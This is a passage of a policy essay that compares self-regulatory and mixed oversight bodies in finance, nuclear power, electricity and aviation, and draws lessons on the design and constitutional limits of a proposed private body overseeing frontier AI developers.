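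The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, weighted towards risky ones, read the working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB publishes the serious failings it finds in those audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. An AI body could adopt this rule to give developers a reason to fix weak safeguards before outsiders learn how to exploit them.

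Several studies have found that these inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of which American inspectors could not examine because foreign governments kept them out. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections of the companies' auditors began, apparently because investors trusted the numbers more.

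Inspections probably also drove weak audit firms out of the market. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that left after the act and judged them to be of lower quality than those that stayed. These studies rely on indirect measures of quality because nobody can observe most bad audits directly, but they use different methods and their findings agree.

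The results are still open to criticism. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, though they focus on risky audits, so these figures are worse than the average. For many years the PCAOB rarely punished firms. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that the PCAOB had fined the American arms of the four largest firms a total of only $6.5 million over 16 years.

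**The KPMG leak** showed another weakness. KPMG, one of those four firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors would review. Former colleagues at the PCAOB then passed on further plans, one of them while hoping for a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG partners had staff re-examine the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2017 a KPMG partner learned of the scheme and reported it, and the firm told the authorities and dismissed several partners. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle this matter and a separate one about staff cheating on training exams.

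An AI body with secret tests would face the same temptation, and probably a stronger one, because testers and developers recruit from the same small group of people. It would help to limit how many employees see a full test and to require a waiting period before testers may join a company they have tested.

The PCAOB's independence from politics has proved fragile. The SEC replaced the entire board in 2017 and 2018, dismissed its chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025, each time after a change of president. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the PCAOB duplicated the SEC and cost too much. Opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the agreements that let them work abroad, including in China. The proposal failed when the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a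 budget bill. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget about 9 percent below the previous year's and cut the chair's salary roughly in half, from more than $600,000, which was far above federal pay. Even if Congress exempts a mixed body from the government's salary limits, the agency that supervises it may later be able to cut its salaries.

### From an accountants' club to an international standard

Gadinis wants AI companies to follow the example of the IASB. Professional accounting bodies set up its predecessor in London in 1973, and for about 25 years, in his words, "it was a club". Its members worked part-time and represented their national professions. The SEC then refused to recognise the body's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the IASB took over, with mostly full-time members who had given up their positions at firms and were paid by a foundation that the industry did not control.

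The board's independence from the industry left open who would hold it to account. In 2009, a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, began to supervise the foundation. They approve its trustees, who appoint the board. Gadinis describes this power as a veto over who sits on the board. The authorities cannot veto an accounting standard. This arrangement gives governments a say in who writes the rules but makes it harder for them to change a particular rule for a favoured company.

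More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards set by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The United States does not, though its own standard-setter has a similar design. The IASB cannot punish a company that breaks a rule. It depends on governments to adopt the standards, on auditors to check the accounts and on securities regulators to act against violations. An AI standards board that followed this model without such institutions would have no way to make a developer comply.

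Governments can also threaten to stop using a body's standards. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European officials wanted to let banks avoid reporting some losses at market prices, and they threatened to rewrite the rule for Europe themselves. The IASB changed the standard within days, skipping its usual public consultation. Its members were full-time and had secure salaries, but they gave way because their largest adopter might have left. An AI standards board would be at least as exposed to this pressure, since nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China.

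### Credit ratings, where the customer paid

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

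Regulators made the problem worse by requiring banks, insurers and pension funds to hold bonds with good ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised, so issuers needed a rating whether or not anyone believed it. Banks selling complicated mortgage securities could also approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006. McIntosh (2026), in *Credit Ratings and the Unequal Costs of the 2008 Crisis*, counts issuer-paid ratings among the factors that contributed to the crisis. Another cause was that many of the agencies' models wrongly assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

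A 2006 law gave the SEC power to register credit rating agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. The SEC could therefore check an agency's paperwork but could not say that its ratings were wrong. After the financial crisis, the Senate voted to have a public board, instead of the issuer, choose which agency would rate each new complex security. The final law required only a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

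| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms elect some governors, and the board appoints most of the others | Member firms, through compulsory fees | The SEC, which approves its rules and hears appeals |
| PCAOB | The SEC | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The SEC, which approves its rules and budget |
| IASB | Trustees whom public authorities approve | National levies, accounting firms and other contributors | Each government decides whether to adopt its standards |
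| Credit-rating agencies | Their owners | Mostly the issuers they rate | The SEC, which may not regulate their methods |

Developers would also choose and pay their own assessors under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law. Audits improved after 2002, when someone began re-inspecting the auditors' work. Licensing or registering assessors does not provide that check.

### Can AI borrow the model?

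Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, thinks this record shows that AI policymakers should limit self-regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation. He opposes relying on it alone, partly because this could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026), a newsletter from the Roosevelt Institute, where he is a fellow, quotes his view that self-regulation can be only a small part of the framework.

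Supporters of the model reply, for example in the Lawfare article on supervised self-regulation, that FINRA's legal powers set it apart from voluntary promises. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, argues that self-regulation can be in companies' economic interest even before Congress passes a law. Federal agencies could encourage it by making certain benchmarks a condition of government contracts. That might work for developers that want to sell to the government, but they could meet the benchmarks on the models they sell to agencies and ignore them on others.

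The two sides disagree about how much work the private body should do, but no serious defender of FINRA wants to abolish the SEC. FINRA's role is not "small", since it handles most of the routine supervision of brokers. But Steele is right that when the NASD failed, economists, investors' lawyers, the SEC and the Justice Department corrected it, and all of them had powers or information that it did not control. An AI body would need a similar set of outsiders from the beginning.

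The Cato Institute argues that close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, while loose supervision leaves public power in private hands. The PCAOB is supervised fairly closely, and its inspections have worked reasonably well, so some delay seems worth accepting for enforcement. Delay is less acceptable for tests that soon go out of date.

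Several conditions that helped in finance are missing in AI. FINRA has about 3,200 members, and its regulatory fees for 2026 average about $340,000 per member, so no ordinary firm can threaten the budget by complaining. If FINRA expels a firm, customers have thousands of alternatives. A body for five frontier developers would depend on each for about a fifth of its levy, and expelling one would remove a large part of the market. Auditing is a closer comparison, because Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four firms able to audit most of the largest companies. When prosecutors let KPMG avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters in 2005, many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four to three.

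Measurement is also much easier in finance than in AI. An examiner can establish whether a broker reported a trade late or has enough capital, and two competent accountants will usually agree on most of a company's balance sheet. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI lacks both reliable tests and an accepted way to turn a test result into a change in how a company deploys its model. Without an accepted way to do this, a panel of industry and public members could agree on all the evidence and still have no rule for acting on it.

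Christie and Schultz could catch the Nasdaq dealers because prices were public. Most evidence about an unreleased model stays inside the company, so an academic cannot easily notice that an AI overseer is ignoring a problem. Publishing test methods and overall results would allow some of this outside scrutiny, although some findings about weapons would have to stay secret.

Finance also relies on repairing harm after it happens. FINRA can order a broker to repay a customer, and a company can publish corrected accounts. Neither remedy helps if a model has enabled a biological attack, or if its weights are already on computers around the world. An overseer of frontier developers therefore has to do much more of its work before release than FINRA does before a trade.

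## The record of mixed bodies in nuclear power, electricity and aviation

Nuclear power, electricity and aviation are closer to frontier AI than finance is, because nobody can undo a reactor meltdown or a plane crash. In all three industries the United States relies on private experts backed by a government agency. In nuclear power the experts work for an institute that the plant operators control. In electricity they work for an independent corporation that writes binding rules, and in aviation many of them work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they approve.

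### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote.

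INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies. Outsiders sit only on an advisory council. No public official has a seat on the board, so the mixed arrangement here is the pairing of INPO with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. It described an inspection as follows:

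1. INPO assembles a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for that inspection only. The one-time members can't come from the utility under inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two on its report. It also watches operators handle simulated emergencies.
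3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown.

About 40 percent of plants had a grade of 1 at the time, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO has since made its inspections more flexible. It now alternates full reviews by 18 to 25 experts with visits by teams as small as four, and sends more people to weaker plants.

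The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes the operators' situation after Three Mile Island, when they realised that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all. Before that, Rees found, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Federal law strengthens the common interest by making every operator contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor an operator owns. Devanney, a blogger scathing about the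 NRC, calls the operators "the effective insurers of each other".

### The regulator behind INPO

The Government Accountability Office noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over utilities. INPO's strongest penalty is to suspend a company's membership. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. The NRC still does its own inspections.

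INPO needs the NRC because peer pressure alone can fail, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987. Peer pressure worked quickly once the company needed the government's permission to reopen. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

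INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant employees will speak frankly. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public because INPO had provided them voluntarily, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether a plant deserves its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

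### How much safer did INPO make the plants?

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell measured part of the change in *Learning by Accident?* (1996), which covered 47 plants that were operating before 1976. They estimated the hazard of an unplanned outage, the risk at any given moment that a running reactor will have to shut down unexpectedly. More than 70 percent of these outages began with a scram, a rapid shutdown that strains equipment and can lead to further failures.

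In their model, the hazard after a reactor has run for time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*a* + *bx*)

where *h*₀ is a baseline that all the plants share, *a* is specific to one plant in one period, and *x* covers recent refuelling and repairs. Simple counts of outages per year would have exaggerated the early improvement, because plants spent more time switched off after the accident and a reactor that isn't running can't have an unplanned outage.

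The average hazard was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The plants with the worst records improved most. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina went from twice the original average to 0.6 times that average. Some of this may be luck, since a plant with an unusually bad few years tends to do better afterwards, but luck would not halve the average for all the plants. Peach Bottom's two reactors showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period.

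These figures can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Every nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Meanwhile, the NRC increased its inspections, required more training and made utilities redesign their control rooms. David and colleagues themselves describe the safety effort as led by the NRC.

Deregulation and changes in ownership may also explain later gains at nuclear plants. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* associates these changes with a 10 percent rise in operating efficiency, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of nuclear licensing, examines whether public pressure and closer regulation made plants safer, but reports that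 its data can't credibly establish cause. INPO probably helped, given how many experienced people it sends into plants, but nobody has shown by how much.

INPO may also find it harder to keep the whole industry in its membership. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that start-ups with new reactor designs are hesitating to join. By April, only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies and expected more to join as their projects advanced. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small commercial reactors.

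The NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Similarly, if private inspectors of AI companies do well, politicians may cut the public inspectors whose powers made companies listen to the private ones.

### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as an association of utilities that wrote voluntary standards for keeping the power grid stable. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the local utility's alarm system was not working. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An investigation by the two governments found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them.

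Congress gave the standards legal force in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one private organisation to write and enforce them, and FERC chose NERC. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information.

Industry experts draft each standard and companies vote on it. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, then sends it to FERC. Under the act, FERC may approve a standard that is reasonable, in the public interest and not unduly discriminatory, and must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can send a standard back but can't rewrite it. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem.

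This division suits a technical field because engineers write the rules and officials decide whether they are good enough. Its weak point is the industry vote, which can delay or weaken a standard before FERC sees it. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2007) required NERC to report its ballot results every quarter.

NERC in turn delegates much of the monitoring to regional organisations, but FERC has to approve each agreement and can change it (FERC, 2020). When a company breaks a standard, the regional organisation assesses the risk and NERC can impose a penalty. FERC can then approve the penalty, change it, send it back or bring its own case. The act also lets FERC penalise a company on its own initiative (FERC, 2009).

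The legal maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day, but actual penalties vary widely:

| Company or agency | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Power & Light, 2009 | $25 million | A 2008 blackout in Florida |
| A utility that NERC did not name, 2019 | $10 million | 127 violations of cybersecurity standards |
| Southwestern Power Administration, 2011 | $19,500 | Violations of reliability standards |

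The smallest of these penalties led to a long dispute because the Southwestern Power Administration is a federal agency. FERC's *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2012) upheld the penalty, but an appeals court overturned it in 2014 because Congress had not clearly authorised fines against federal agencies. An AI statute should therefore specify whether its penalties cover government laboratories that train or run frontier models.

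In 2016 FERC also moved to obtain access to NERC's databases on equipment failures and outages, partly to judge for itself whether new standards were necessary, according to the Troutman Energy Report. For roughly its first decade as supervisor, FERC had relied more heavily on what NERC chose to tell it.

The United States has not had a blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the standards became compulsory, but this is weak evidence that they work, because such blackouts were already rare. The evidence that the system can be slow is stronger. In February 2011 a freeze knocked out power plants in Texas, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter. NERC issued guidance but no compulsory standard. Ten years later another freeze caused blackouts across the state, and more than 200 people died in the storm. FERC approved compulsory standards for cold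 weather that August, and they took effect in April 2023. A similar delay would be a bigger problem for AI, because the risks from winter weather change slowly, while an AI standard can be out of date within months.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly, but it has never had enough specialists to check every part. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturers, to approve technical work on its behalf. The oil spill commission praised this arrangement in 2011 as a good way for industry and government to share experts.

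By then the FAA had given Boeing a larger role through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. Under it, the FAA authorises a company, and the company chooses which of its employees will act for the government. Those employees stay on the company's payroll while they check designs and test results against federal rules. The FAA decides how involved to be in each part of the work and issues the final certificate. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress in 2019 that this was "not self-certification" because his agency kept strict authority over the process, according to Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*.

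He was defending the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered the software, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which reduced the attention it received, Good Morning America reported. Boeing also discovered that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on more than 80 percent of its MAX aircraft. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, wrote that the company kept building the planes and concealed the defect from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

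Boeing's delegates were also under pressure from their employer. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) cites an internal 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure. Government experts faced pressure too, and Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical staff. AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes* quotes the committee calling the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient". The Transportation Department's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, agreed that flaws in delegation contributed to the weak oversight.

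A panel of outside safety experts argued in early 2020 against dismantling the FAA's delegation system, which it credited with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* predicted that the victims' families would be angry. The panel had a point, since accidents became much rarer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work. But that record came partly from the older system, in which the government chose the individual engineers.

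The MAX had also complied with the rules, which troubled the House committee most. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said its chairman, Peter DeFazio, according to Good Morning America. An AI developer's model could similarly pass every required test and still have a danger nobody thought to test for.

### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

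- The FAA must approve the individual employees whom a company selects as delegates, and must give them advisers within the agency.
- A manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain work on critical systems.
- Supervisors who interfere with delegates face civil penalties, and manufacturers' employees gain protection as whistleblowers.

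The act also required an expert panel to review how the companies manage their delegates. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (February 2024) found that Boeing had reorganised its programme in ways that made retaliation harder, though still possible. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all.

The conflict extends beyond Boeing. In a Senate Commerce Committee document, an engineer describes having to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

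The FAA can also take back part of what it delegates. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it returned only some of that work in September 2025. An AI agency could usefully copy this sanction, because it limits a company's authority to check its own products without taking them off the market. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the FAA, but he would still have to decide how much of the checking to leave to developers' own employees, since the aviation model does not settle that.

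### When delegation works

Four conditions help to explain these results. Three industries are too few to prove that any of them is essential.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Electricity | Boeing and the FAA | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes, through public opinion, insurance and liability | Yes, because failures spread through the grid | Only a little, since airlines can buy from a rival | Partly |
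| Credible public threat | Yes, the NRC can shut a plant | Not before 2005, but yes since | Strong in law, weak in practice before the crashes | Real but unpredictable |
| Access to information | Good for INPO, more limited for the NRC | Better since FERC sought NERC's data | Poor, because Boeing withheld important facts | Poor, and mostly voluntary |
| Staff free of commercial pressure | Mostly, since visiting peers don't inspect their own employer | Mostly, since NERC's staff don't work for utilities | No, delegates worked for Boeing | Rarely inside the companies, more often outside |

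A common interest in safety is not enough without the threat of government action. Utilities on the same grid depended on each other just as much before 2003, but some still ignored the voluntary standards. The FAA had legal powers, but they were of little use while the agency did not know what MCAS could do.

**Shared exposure** is weaker in AI than in nuclear power. A catastrophe at one developer would probably bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller failure might just send customers to a competitor. When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June, its rivals could keep selling theirs. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could not take each other's customers. Congress could strengthen the common interest by making every frontier developer pay part of the damages from a serious accident at any of them, as it does for reactor owners.

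The **threat of government action** is real, as the June order showed. But a threat improves a company's behaviour only if the company knows what would trigger it, and the order left that unclear. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or something like it, a developer that ignored a private AI body would have no clear reason to expect the government to step in.

**Access to information** is the condition AI companies are furthest from meeting. INPO can send one utility's engineers into another's plant because reactors are similar and operators have few secrets from each other. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned the oil spill commission that companies might resist such inspections if they exposed proprietary technology. The warning applies even more to AI, where a visiting engineer could learn a training method worth billions of dollars. An AI oversight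 body could still copy INPO's practice of circulating lessons from incidents without naming the plant, because a developer can usually explain how a safeguard failed without revealing how it trained the model.

**Commercial pressure** is strong inside AI companies. Employees who test a model before release often own shares in the company and work to its launch date, so making them the government's delegates would recreate Boeing's problem. Testers borrowed from a rival, as INPO does, would also have a conflict of interest, since they might gain from a harsh verdict. Permanent staff who have sold their shares would be safer, and a private body can afford good ones, as INPO does by matching industry pay.

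An AI body should also stay out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying for the oil companies. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. Federal regulators had adopted many of those standards as their own rules. INPO avoids promoting nuclear power to the public or to legislators, partly to protect its credibility as an inspector.

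## Giving the body lawful authority

American constitutional law requires something like FERC's power to reverse what NERC does. Congress may let a private body help govern an industry only if a public agency stays in control. Courts have worked out what counts as control through disputes over coal, telephone subsidies, horse racing and stockbrokers, and their decisions determine much of what an AI statute must contain.

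### Delegation to private bodies

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) limits the power a statute can give private companies over their competitors. A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck it down as delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because it let private parties bind competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. The decision still stands. A statute that bound every frontier developer to release rules agreed by the three largest would have the same defect.

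Congress tried again with coal prices, this time letting boards of producers propose minimum prices that a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission supervised the boards and had the final say on prices, a test courts still use.

The Court applied it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private nonprofit company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate what telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. The Court upheld the company's role because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can review its actions *de novo* (without deferring to the company). But the company only does arithmetic. An AI body that decided how dangerous a model may be would be making policy, so the 1940 coal case is a closer precedent.

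*Consumers' Research* also confirmed that Congress must give the agency itself an "intelligible principle" to follow. An AI statute should therefore specify the risks it covers and the level of safety it requires, and leave the test methods to the body.

### What the horse-racing cases add

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is probably the best legal model for a new AI body, because Congress copied it from securities law in 2020 and has already had to fix it once. The Authority is a private corporation that writes national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its board has five outsiders and four people from the racing industry.

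Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy behind those rules. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both accept the amended rulemaking system.

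The Sixth and Fifth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the whole law again in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions in June 2026. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, fine people and sue them without the FTC's agreement. The FTC could review a fine only after the Authority had imposed it, and had no say over the Authority's lawsuits.

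In August the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey whom the Authority penalises for striking a horse too often. The FTC can watch the same race video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect made a recommendation. Duncan prefers the example of a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. Anyone would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

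AI oversight would include work of both kinds. A benchmark score is like the race video if the agency can rerun the test. A search of a developer's servers is more like the traffic stop, because no later review can undo it. Under a cautious statute, the private body could run tests and read documents that developers must already hand over by law, but only the agency could issue subpoenas or conduct searches.

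These limits belong in the statute itself. In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule that requires its permission before the Authority issues a subpoena or brings an enforcement suit. The Sixth Circuit thinks such rules can keep the Authority subordinate. The Fifth Circuit thinks an agency cannot rewrite a division of work that Congress enacted. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, a drafter has little reason to rely on the more lenient view, since a company based in Texas could bring a challenge in the Fifth Circuit.

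Duncan also lists powers that the SEC has over FINRA but the FTC lacks over the Authority. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over the enforcement of FINRA's rules, withdraw FINRA's recognition, and remove its directors for cause. An AI statute should give its supervising agency all of these powers. But Duncan's court expressly declined to say whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

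An agency's approval does not protect a bad decision from ordinary judicial review. Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026) reports that a federal court in Kentucky rejected the Authority's method of basing fees on each state's prize money, finding it arbitrary. An agency that approves a levy on AI developers, or a threshold for regulating them, should put its reasons on the record.

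### Alpine and the power to stop a company

The main challenge to FINRA comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage. According to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, the dispute began in March 2022, when FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. FINRA later tried to expel Alpine through a faster procedure, under which an expulsion takes effect immediately.

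In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that the SEC's review might come weeks or months after the expulsion, when the firm had already gone out of business (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's other sanctions. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025 (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025).

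On 23 April 2026 trial judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts, holding that it is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine would have to take the eighth count, which claims a right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine plans to appeal. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a similar suit that other brokers have filed in Delaware.

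In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges, because the defendant has a right to a jury. Nobody knows how far the decision extends to a new AI law, so the safest course is for the agency to seek large fines in federal court.

Blocking a model raises the same problem as expelling a broker. If a private body could block a release immediately, a developer might lose months of sales before any official looked at the case. But if the block had no effect until the agency had reviewed it, the developer could release a dangerous model in the meantime.

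An AI statute could borrow the waiting period from merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. An AI developer would similarly have to submit its model and wait before releasing it. The private body would test the model during that period and report to the agency, which would decide before the period ended. Because the statute itself would delay the release, no private person would need the power to stop it.

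| Power | What the private body does | What the agency must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Drafts and revises them | Approve, reject or rewrite them, and suspend one at once |
| Inspection | Runs tests and reads records that developers must provide | Issue subpoenas and order searches |
| Fines | Recommends them | Decide afresh, and sue for large ones |
| Blocking a release | Reports its findings during the waiting period | Make the decision, with an appeal to a court |
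| Oversight of the body | Reports to the agency | Do the body's work itself, or withdraw its recognition |

FINRA's routine rules take effect on filing, and the same procedure would let the body introduce new AI tests quickly. But it could weaken the body's legal position, because the government's defense of the racing law relies on no rule taking effect before the FTC approves it. As a compromise, the agency could approve a category of test in advance, such as tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, and let the body change the questions within it. The body would need new approval to change the passing score.

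### Who appoints and dismisses the members

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs "officers of the United States", people who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. The president nominates the most senior officers, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers, but companies can't elect officers of either rank.

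A body avoids this rule if it really is private. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied *Lebron* to the racing Authority and found it private because Congress had "recognized" a private corporation and no public official chose its directors.

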